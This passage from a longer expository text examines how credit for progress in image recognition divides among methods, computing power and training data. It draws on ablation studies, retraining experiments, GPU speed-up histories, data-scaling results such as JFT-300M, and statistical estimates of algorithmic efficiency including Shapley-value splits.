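It is tempting to explain all this by vanishing gradients, but He and colleagues thought that unlikely. Their plain networks already had batch normalisation, and the gradients they measured were of a healthy size. The experiment showed that shortcuts cure the problem without showing what the problem was. (The idea also had a close precedent. In May 2015 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had published highway networks, whose shortcuts contain learned gates. A residual block is roughly a highway block with the gates left open.)

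### Gains that depend on the rest of the network

How much are rectified units worth? Four of the CaffeNet results by Mishkin and colleagues give two very different answers:

| | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | did not learn (guessing gives 0.1%) | 47.5% |
| Rectified units | 47.1% | 49.9% |

Switching from sigmoids to rectified units adds 47 points in a network without batch normalisation, which no network had in 2012, but only 2.4 points in a network with it. Batch normalisation likewise adds 47 points to a network with sigmoids but only 2.8 to one with rectified units. The two techniques solve much of the same problem, so whichever is added first produces most of the gain. Dropout and the large fully connected layers interact in the opposite way, since the layers were harmful without dropout.

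An ablation measures a component's value in one chosen baseline, and these values need not add up to the total. Each technique's share has no single value in an extreme case like this table, though it has an approximate one in milder cases. Mishkin and colleagues combined several small improvements that required almost no extra computing: a learned adjustment of the colours, different functions after the weighted sums, a mix of two kinds of pooling, and a learning rate that fell in a straight line instead of in steps. Together, these changes raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 47.1% to 53.0%, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. They also raised the accuracy of VGGNet, a deeper network from 2014, from 65.1% to 68.2%. But they lowered GoogLeNet's from 61.9% to 60.6%, perhaps because its designers had already tuned it so closely.

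Lowering the learning rate linearly during training, a detail unlikely to appear in a history of the field, added 2.2 points to CaffeNet on its own. That is more than any of the four measured components added to AlexNet, although the two experiments used different image sizes.

### A 1989 network with later methods

Another kind of experiment applies later techniques to an old network. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks adapted from his post about the rebuild, presents the 1989 network as a real-world application of a network trained end to end by backpropagation, whereas people had set some of the weights in earlier networks by hand.

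The network had only 9,760 weights and 7,291 training images. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. LeCun's team had reported 102 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, and the rebuilt version made 82. Karpathy then added later methods one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
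|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Loss based on the logarithm of the correct class's probability | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

The changes reduced errors by 61% without adding training images or increasing the computation needed to read a digit. However, training took almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant nearly 12 days on a workstation instead of three. Karpathy found that the extra training passes barely helped the original network. Rectified units, AlexNet's most celebrated component, also gave no substantial gain on their own, because the gradient has little chance to vanish in a network with only four layers.

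Karpathy also compared the methods on a larger training set of 50,000 images, where the old ones made 54 mistakes and the new ones 24. The new methods removed 30 mistakes with this set, compared with 50 with the smaller one, so here too the share of the improvement credited to data or to methods depends on which is changed first.

The rerun is still only a small demonstration on digits. Karpathy judged every change on the same test images, so the final score may be slightly too good, and differences as small as 82 against 87 could be chance. He also knew which methods to try because other people had spent three decades finding out, much of that time on faster computers. Even with that knowledge, he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

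### Old designs with new training recipes

ResNet-50, the 50-layer member of the ResNet family, became researchers' standard comparison for new designs. They often trained the new design with the latest methods but took ResNet-50's score from an old paper. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained ResNet-50 with up-to-date methods too. They blended pairs of training images or pasted a piece of one into another, distorted images at random, skipped some residual blocks during training, and replaced the loss and the rule for adjusting the weights.

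Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from the original 75.3% to 80.4% with the same contest photographs. A small design change that had become customary may account for a little of this gain, since a recipe much like the original reached 76.1% with it. The best result took 600 passes through the training images, against 90 originally. A version that used less computing reached 78.1% with only 100 passes and training images of 160 by 160 pixels, which by pixel count required a little over half the original arithmetic. At least two points of the gain therefore came from better methods without additional computing.

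These gains are as large as those from well-known design changes. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 78.3% with the older recipe, less than ResNet-50 with the new one. EfficientNet-B4, a later design that needs about as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50, had a published score of 82.9%. Its lead over ResNet-50 was 6.8 points with the older ResNet recipe and 2.5 with the new one, so most of the original gap came from training rather than design.

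Training every network with the same recipe can also make a comparison unfair, because the recipe may suit one network better than another. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a network of similar size that compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. ResNet-50 was more accurate with the first recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate with the second (80.4% to 79.2%).

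A lead of 0.3 points may be due to chance. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe 100 times, varying only random choices such as the starting weights, and accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%. Many ablations, including some of their own, compare single runs that differ by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Random variation is far too small to explain gains of several points, such as those from residual connections in the 34-layer network.

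A fair comparison would train each design with the recipe that suits it best. Wightman and colleagues consider this unrealistic because nobody has the time and resources to find the best recipe for every design. Published differences between designs therefore partly reflect how many training runs each team could do.

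## Experiments that change the amount of data or computing power

Ablations change the network and keep the training images fixed. Researchers can also keep the network fixed and change the number of training images or the amount of arithmetic used in training, but these two are hard to change separately. Making four passes through ten times as many images also takes ten times as much arithmetic, so either increase could be the reason accuracy improves.

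### Early training on graphics cards

Researchers tried graphics cards years before AlexNet, at first with modest results. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, reported that a small fully connected network ran more than three times as fast as on an ordinary 3 GHz processor. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, measured a speed-up of 3.1 to 4.1 times for convolutional networks that read characters. But they also made the code for the ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times faster by rewriting the sliding filters as one large matrix multiplication, so the card was only about a third faster than well-written processor code. Every reported speed-up depends on how efficient the slower program was.

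The cards were also awkward to program. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) recall in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that until 2007 programmers had to turn every calculation into a set of drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a language similar to C, and much larger speed-ups followed. Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a speed-up of about 100 times in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported up to 70 times for networks that learn from unlabelled data, although another version of their abstract gives 55. They cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

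Cireşan and colleagues, the Swiss group that later built DanNet, used a graphics card to train plain, fully connected networks on handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation, 40 times faster than on a processor. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours, which would have taken about 190 days without the card. It misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, against 70 for an earlier network of the same plain type with a single layer of 800 units. The group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their result shows that more computing power could revive a method many had written off. However, they distorted the training digits afresh on every pass, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice, and without those new examples it might well have overfitted.

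A year later they published a fast program for convolutional networks. According to Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, it ran 10 times faster than an optimised processor version for small networks and over 60 times faster for very large ones. One pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. They could now afford to repeat experiments, including one that changed only the size of the network. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training:

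| Filters per layer | Random shifts of the training images | Test error | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 28.9% | 93 seconds |
| 100 | yes | 20.3% | 111 seconds |
| 200 | yes | 19.9% | 248 seconds |
| 300 | yes | 19.5% | 532 seconds |
| 400 | yes | 19.5% | 875 seconds |

Shifting the images by up to 5% reduced error by 8.6 points and added 18 seconds to each pass. Using four times as many filters reduced error by less than one point and made each pass almost eight times longer. With only 50,000 small photographs to learn from, the larger networks gained little from the extra computation.

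### AlexNet's training run

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. Each had 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so he put half of the filters on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that about 90 passes through 1.2 million images took five to six days.

The layer sizes are enough to work out the training compute. Labelling one photograph takes about 724 million multiplications and as many additions, or 1.45 billion FLOPs. The convolutional layers do 92% of this work with about 4% of the weights, because they apply each weight at many positions. Learning from a photograph costs about three times as much as labelling it: backpropagation calculates one set of gradients for each layer's weights and another for its inputs, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The total is

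$$3 \times (1.45 \times 10^9) \times 90 \times (1.2 \times 10^6) \approx 4.7 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

A GTX 580 has 512 arithmetic units running at 1.544 GHz, and each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, for a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOPs a second, or 3.16 × 10¹² for two cards. The two cards could have done 1.37 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in five days or 1.64 × 10¹⁸ in six, so Krizhevsky's program used between 29% and 34% of their theoretical capacity. The program's FLOP count comes from the design of the network rather than the running time, so the calculation isn't circular. Estimates for other systems often start from the running time and assume a utilisation rate, so they can't be used to check that rate.

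If the Swiss group's speed-ups of 10 to 60 times applied to AlexNet, training it once on one ordinary processor would have taken between four months and two years. In the year that Krizhevsky spent adjusting the network, his two graphics cards could have completed about 60 full training runs. The cards may have mattered as much for this trial and error as for the final training.

A large cluster of ordinary processors could also do this much arithmetic. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections that Google trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) notes that another team then matched that cluster's performance with 12 graphics cards, which gave a student at home the kind of computing that had previously required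 a data centre.

AlexNet's contest entries also allow a rough comparison between extra computing and extra data. A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation images. Averaging the predictions of five such networks, which took five times the training compute, reduced the error to 16.4%. A single network that was pretrained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs, then adapted to the contest task, had an error of 16.6%. Five times the computing and twelve times the images gave almost the same gain. The comparison is rough because the pretrained network also had an extra layer and must have needed much more computing.

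### Growth of the largest training runs

Other teams soon used many more graphics cards. By 2015 the Chinese company Baidu had a machine with 144 of them and about 190 times the peak speed of Krizhevsky's pair. Speed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of cards, because they have to exchange gradients after every step. Wu and colleagues found that 64 cards processed images 47 times as fast as one card, and that 32 cards reached 80% accuracy 24.7 times as fast as one.

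OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth must therefore have come from using more chips, chips better suited to the work, and longer runs. We can learn little about image recognition from this estimate, because AlphaGo Zero was a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

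These numbers make the growth rate look more certain than it is. OpenAI included only well-known systems that used a lot of computing power for their time and had enough published detail. *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the 3.4-month doubling had largely continued up to GPT-3, the 2020 language model. A later count, which included more systems and ran to 2022, gave a doubling time of 5.7 months. Over five years, the faster rate means growth of about 200,000-fold and the slower one about 1,500-fold. The choice of systems and years is enough to explain the difference. Both rates are far above the old pace of chip improvement.

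### Training on 300 million images

While computing power grew, the standard training set for image recognition stayed at about a million photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of using a much larger one, JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels using web page text, links between pages and user behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for example, were labelled "tortoise". The categories also varied greatly in size, with over two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

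Google's team trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network, for four passes through this collection. It took two months on 50 graphics processors. From the size of the network and the images, the run needed roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 200 times as many as AlexNet. The team then adapted the network to several tasks and compared it with the same design pretrained on ImageNet (all scores are percentages, and higher is better):

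| Task | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on JFT-300M | Pretrained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, COCO images | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Finding objects, PASCAL VOC images | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Assigning a class to every pixel, PASCAL VOC images | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints, COCO images | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

COCO is a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The larger dataset helped on every task despite its poor labels. On ImageNet, the network reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy after pretraining and 77.5% when trained from scratch.

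A gain of 1.7 points is small for 250 times as many images. Sun and colleagues' from-scratch network was already 1.1 points better than the version ResNet's designers had released, without any new photographs. Four years later, Wightman and colleagues' training recipe brought the smaller ResNet-50 to 80.4% with the contest images alone. Better methods eventually gave more than the 300 million images had, although that recipe was not available to Google's team in 2017. A network could also benefit from both better methods and more images.

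Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in JFT-300M. When they removed these images from the test, accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points, so memorised test images do not explain the gain.

They also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Scores for finding objects and for labelling pixels rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million. They did not report this curve for ImageNet accuracy. The number of categories mattered much less. With 30 million images, a model trained on about 1,000 categories scored 31.2% on COCO, and one trained on all 18,000 scored 31.9%.

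However, the subsets did not isolate the effect of data, because each network made four passes through its own subset. The network with 10 million images therefore did only a thirtieth of the arithmetic of the network with 300 million. Four passes are probably too few for a small dataset. The network with 30 million images scored 31.9%, lower than the 34.5% of a network that made 150 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million, although both processed a broadly similar number of pictures. ImageNet's cleaner labels may account for some of this. But the learning rate in Google's runs also fell on a slow schedule meant for the full collection, so the smaller runs ended before it had fallen much. The curve probably overstates how much additional images would help if every network were trained to completion. Sun and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, since they chose their settings from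 experience with a million images and better settings might have improved the results with 300 million.

### What logarithmic growth costs

If a score rises with the logarithm of the number of images $N$, then

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10} N,$$

and every tenfold increase in data adds the same $b$ points. Suppose $b$ is 2. Going from one million images to ten million takes nine million new images and adds two points. The next two points take 90 million, and the two after that 900 million. The value of one more image is inversely proportional to the number already in the collection, so an image added to 300 million is worth 1/300 as much as one added to a million.

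Labelling by hand soon becomes impractical when datasets grow tenfold at each step. At the rates in ImageNet's early plans, each usable photograph took about 15 seconds of work, so 300 million would take one person 143 years without a break. The next step, to three billion, would bring the total to 1,430 years. Automatic labels avoid this work, but training time still grows with the number of images. Four passes through 300 million images occupied Google's 50 processors for two months, and four passes through three billion would have occupied them for 20.

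A logarithmic curve can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, covered a much wider range and fitted a curve that levels off:

$$E = a(C + d)^{-b} + c.$$

$E$ is the error rate and $C$ is the training compute, assuming that researchers choose the best network size and length of training for each amount of compute. The constant $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and $d$ adjusts the curve for very small amounts, where even guessing gets some answers right. Suppose that $c$ is 8%, the current error is 24%, and $b$ is 0.3. Using ten times as much compute then halves the removable error from 16 points to 8, so the total error falls to 16%. The next two tenfold increases bring it to 12% and 10%. In this example, each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the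 error by half as much.

### When larger networks can use more images

The benefit of extra data also depends on the network. In Sun and colleagues' tests, pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet added 3 points to the COCO score of the 152-layer ResNet but only 1.9 to that of the 50-layer version. An earlier team had trained on up to 100 million photographs from the website Flickr and found that the benefit for object detection levelled off. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may have been because the Flickr photographs were less varied and had noisier labels, or because the earlier team's networks, AlexNet and VGG, were too small.

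Zhai and colleagues varied both the amount of data and the computing power in one experiment. They trained vision transformers, the same patch-comparing type of network as DeiT-S, with between five million and two billion weights, on datasets of between one million and three billion images. To test what a network had learned, they trained only a simple final layer on ten labelled photographs from each ImageNet class.

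The smallest network had the same error regardless of dataset size, so a researcher who tested only that network would have concluded that more data didn't help. A much larger network's error got no lower than 27% with 30 million training images but fell to 19% with more. The largest networks still improved when the dataset grew from one billion images to three billion. Larger networks also learned more from each image. The smallest network had to process nearly 100 times as many images to match the error of the much larger one, though it needed far less arithmetic for each image.

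A network's design matters as well as its size. The vision transformer, which a Google team introduced in 2020, was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone. With far more pretraining data, it became more accurate than they were. Zhai and colleagues list a top-1 accuracy of 88.55% for the largest of those transformers and 87.54% for a large ResNet. A transformer has to learn from examples much of what a convolutional network's sliding filters build in, so it is less accurate when examples are few. Krizhevsky and colleagues had justified the convolutional design in 2012 as "prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we don't have".

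Training methods can also compensate for some of the missing data. In Wightman and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S performed about as well as ResNet-50 when both were trained on ImageNet alone. This suggests that early transformers did worse in that setting partly because of how people trained them.

Longer training can also replace pretraining. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which networks learned to find objects in COCO images, either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet. The pretrained networks learned faster, but the others caught up when they trained for long enough. The networks trained from scratch remained clearly worse only when they had less than 10% of the COCO images to learn from. A researcher who stopped training early would have attributed the pretrained networks' advantage to the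 ImageNet photographs, although more computing could also have provided the same gain.

### Choosing images instead of adding them

Images are not interchangeable, although these experiments mostly treat them that way. Emam and colleagues describe a Facebook study that pretrained networks on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using the hashtags as labels. A network that used only photographs whose hashtags matched the categories of the target task did better on that task than one that used the whole collection, which had billions more photographs.

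Zhai and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Replacing JFT-300M with images from its three-billion-image successor improved ImageNet accuracy by about one point, with the same network and amount of training. The advantage appeared before the network had gone through the smaller collection once, so repeated images could not have caused all of it. The new collection must have had better labels or a more useful mix of pictures.

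In 2025, Xiao Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared collections of one, ten and 100 billion images with accompanying text. Accuracy on many common benchmarks had nearly stopped rising at the largest size. The additional images helped more with pictures from cultures that those benchmarks barely cover, and with less widely used languages. The same year, Oriane Siméoni and colleagues at Meta selected 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion for DINOv3, a vision transformer with seven billion weights that learns without labels. They did this partly by grouping similar pictures and sampling across the groups, and partly by looking for pictures that resembled those in standard datasets. The selected images gave better results than unselected ones from the same pool.

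Wang and colleagues found, however, that a common automatic filter, which keeps only images that closely match their text, can make a collection less culturally diverse while improving scores on the usual tests.

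## Statistical estimates of each cause's share

Controlled experiments measure the effect of one change on one network. To divide several years of progress among methods, computing and data, researchers need a common unit. They have mostly used computing power, measuring a better method by the extra FLOPs that would have given the same gain without it.

### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less arithmetic

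Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOPs needed to train AlexNet and later networks to the same accuracy on ImageNet. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the final result of their own retrained AlexNet. (The original network had reached 81.8%.) They trained the later networks on the same photographs, mostly with publicly available example code.

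The saving has two parts. A network can need fewer passes through the training images, or less arithmetic in each pass:

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
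| EfficientNet-B0, 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass through the training data as AlexNet, but it matched AlexNet's accuracy in an eleventh as many passes. By 2019, the compute needed to train a network to that accuracy had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months according to Hernandez and Brown. Chips that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

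The exact figure depends on details of the procedure. With the standard training schedule, many of the later networks hit the target on pass 31, just after the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value. Hernandez and Brown gave these networks a smoother schedule, which often cut the compute they needed by a factor of two to four, but kept AlexNet's original stepped schedule. AlexNet had also already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the saving 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

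The method also understates the saving in other ways. Designers built the later networks for much higher accuracy than AlexNet's, so most of them are larger than this target requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute. Starting the count at AlexNet also leaves out its advance over hand-designed features. Nobody knows how much compute the older systems would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether any amount would have been enough.

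### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, which makes training runs from different years comparable. If a 2018 network needs 1/25 of the compute that 2012 methods would have needed for the same result, each of its FLOPs counts as 25 FLOPs from 2012.

Hernandez and Brown combined this saving with OpenAI's estimate of how much the largest training runs had grown between 2012 and 2018:

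$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7.5 \text{ million}.$$

Raw compute doubled about 18 times, and better methods contributed the equivalent of another four to five doublings, so methods account for roughly a fifth of the total. But no single system had both gains. The 300,000-fold growth in compute is for AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and the 25-fold gain from better methods is for networks that classify photographs about as well as AlexNet did. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They think 25 is probably too low for the largest systems, because the compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years.

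The product is weak evidence about the ImageNet contest, where computing grew much more slowly. Training ResNet-50 took roughly six times as many FLOPs as training AlexNet.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, worked from published results instead of retraining networks. For 124 systems tested on ImageNet, they recorded the year, the training compute, the number of training images and the top-1 accuracy. They then looked for the equations that best predicted accuracy from the other three. Leaving out random error, these are

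$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D),$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154 \ln c, \qquad D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063 \ln d.$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 2012, $c$ is training compute as a multiple of AlexNet's, and $d$ is the number of training images as a multiple of 1.28 million. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so each factor lies between 0 and 1. Because the equations multiply the two sigmoids, a shortage of either compute or images limits accuracy, however much there is of the other. For AlexNet, $t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

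These equations represent better methods only by the passing of time. A year adds 0.159 to $C$, the same as a 2.8-fold increase in compute, so better methods halve the compute needed for a given $C$ about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, the halving time averaged 8.95 months, and 95% of the results lay between 3.55 and 25.40 months.

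Dividing an improvement between causes is harder because, as in the ablations, a cause's contribution depends on what else has already changed. Suppose better methods alone would add 6 points of accuracy, more computing alone would add 4, and both together would add 16. If the methods come first, they account for 6 points and computing for the other 10. If computing comes first, it accounts for 4 and the methods for 12. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives methods (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points and computing (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. The shares always add up to the total. Of the 16 points, 6 appear only when both changes are present. The Shapley value splits these equally, which is a fair convention but doesn't measure which cause mattered more to the joint effect.

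Applied to well-known networks, the method gives these shares:

| Comparison | Methods | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that methods and computing contributed about equally to progress in computer vision overall, though methods mattered more in the early years and computing in the later ones.

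The first row compares AlexNet with ResNet-50, which appeared three years later and used about six times the compute. The equations predict an accuracy of 68.8% with three years of better methods and AlexNet's compute, 65.3% with six times the compute and 2012 methods, and 72.3% with both changes. Averaging each change's contribution over the two orders in which they can be applied attributes 7.6 of the 11.6 points gained to methods and 4.1 to compute, or 65% and 35%.

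This calculation uses nothing about ResNet-50 except its date, its compute and its training images. Any other network from 2015 with the same compute and images would get the same split, even a bad one. The 64.9% is therefore no measurement of what residual connections or batch normalisation achieved. It is three years of progress at the average pace of a whole decade, compared with a sixfold increase in compute. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant pace because they had too few early networks to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. (Their table also lists the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, while its other rows imply 13.8.)

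### Why data gets no credit before 2016

AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs, so data's share is zero regardless of the order in which the causes are added. That correctly describes what changed between 2012 and 2015, but it doesn't mean the photographs were unimportant.

A necessary condition is something without which the result would not have happened. A marginal contribution is the difference that a change in one factor makes, given the state of the others. An extension of the earlier example shows that a necessary factor can have no marginal contribution. Suppose that methods and computing add nothing without a large labelled dataset, and that the dataset adds nothing without at least one of them. If the comparison starts after the dataset was built, methods get 9 points, computing 7 and data none. If it starts before, averaging over the six possible orders of the three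 causes gives data 7 points, methods 5 and computing 4. Changing only the starting date moves data from no credit to the largest share.

The fitted equations do not reliably predict how AlexNet would have performed with far fewer images. With 1,280 photographs, little more than one per class, they predict an accuracy of 56%, less than 5 points below their prediction for the full set. That is far too high to be plausible for a network with 60 million weights. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the equations may fail far from the range of their data, and that their sample is too small to estimate the effect of the number of images precisely. Their estimates for data apply to images added beyond ImageNet, such as the billions used to train the largest vision transformers.

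### How firm the estimates are

A sample of 124 systems is small for equations with six coefficients and a noise term. Quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resamples the fit jumped from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a mild preference for small coefficients to keep the results realistic. Later networks also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the year from the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this correlation as a common problem in such studies.

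The choice of accuracy target is another source of uncertainty. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the required compute had fallen for several targets:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Their equations suggest why the last number is so small. With 2012 methods and the contest's photographs, $\sigma(D)$ is 0.856, so accuracy can't exceed 85.6% however much computing is used. For a target of 88%, the saving from later methods is therefore infinite. Below 85.6%, the choice of target matters much less. Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as the 16 months they found for AlexNet's accuracy.

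Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the low target is one reason Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, but their own table gives 7.7 months at about AlexNet's level, less than half of 16, so the target can't explain the difference. They also point to faster software, which may have benefited Hernandez and Brown's retrained AlexNet. But faster software shortens the running time without changing how many FLOPs a network needs, and both studies mainly count FLOPs. The samples also differ. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained networks and those designed by automated search, while Hernandez and Brown relied on retraining and ended with EfficientNet, which was designed using such a search.

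The split between methods and computing is thus much less certain than a figure like 64.9% suggests. If methods had halved the required compute every 16 months instead of every eight, the same calculation for AlexNet and ResNet-50 would put the share due to methods at a little under half.

### Gains that grow with scale

Erdil and Besiroglu's equations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute required for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

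In small networks they found nothing like that. Together, all the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Transformers compare all the words in a passage with one another, while LSTMs, an older kind of network, read text in sequence and carry a memory forward. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

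The part of the loss that training can remove fell as $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers and $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs, where $C$ now stands for training compute. A transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with compute $C$ using an amount proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or $C^{0.72}$. The factor by which the transformer reduces the compute needed grows as $C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles when the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

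Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. They extrapolated very far, since their largest transformer had 29 million weights and their curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about a millionth of a large run in 2023. If the curves must still match the measurements at the small end, a 25% smaller gap between the two exponents reduces the total to 485-fold, and a 25% larger gap raises it to almost 36,000-fold.

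Scale dependence also means that the measured pace of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all include the same later improvement. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

They ran no experiments on images, so the 88% may not hold for vision. Some vision results fit the pattern. Residual connections helped deeper networks more, and vision transformers needed very large training sets to overtake convolutional networks. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention that a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when Karpathy gave it the same compute as the 1989 digit network. But Hernandez and Brown found nearly equal halving times for two levels of accuracy, which suggests that efficiency gains in vision did not depend strongly on scale between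 2012 and 2019.

The problem is probably modest for the mid-2010s. Even if an advantage in vision grew with compute as fast as the transformer's does in language, the sixfold increase in compute from AlexNet to ResNet-50 would enlarge it only 1.7-fold. The comparison between AlexNet and ViT-e is more doubtful. If the transformer design helps only with huge amounts of compute and data, much of the gain is a joint effect of all three, which the Shapley value divides by convention.

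Newer work has not settled how much each cause contributed. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a plausible range from no fall to 50-fold. They assumed the saving was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this assumption.

### The projected cost of fewer errors

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked how much more computing further accuracy would take. They started from statistical theory, in which prediction error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples. If the network has to grow in step with its data, it also needs at least four times as many weights. Training compute scales with weights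 times examples, so it grows at least 16-fold.

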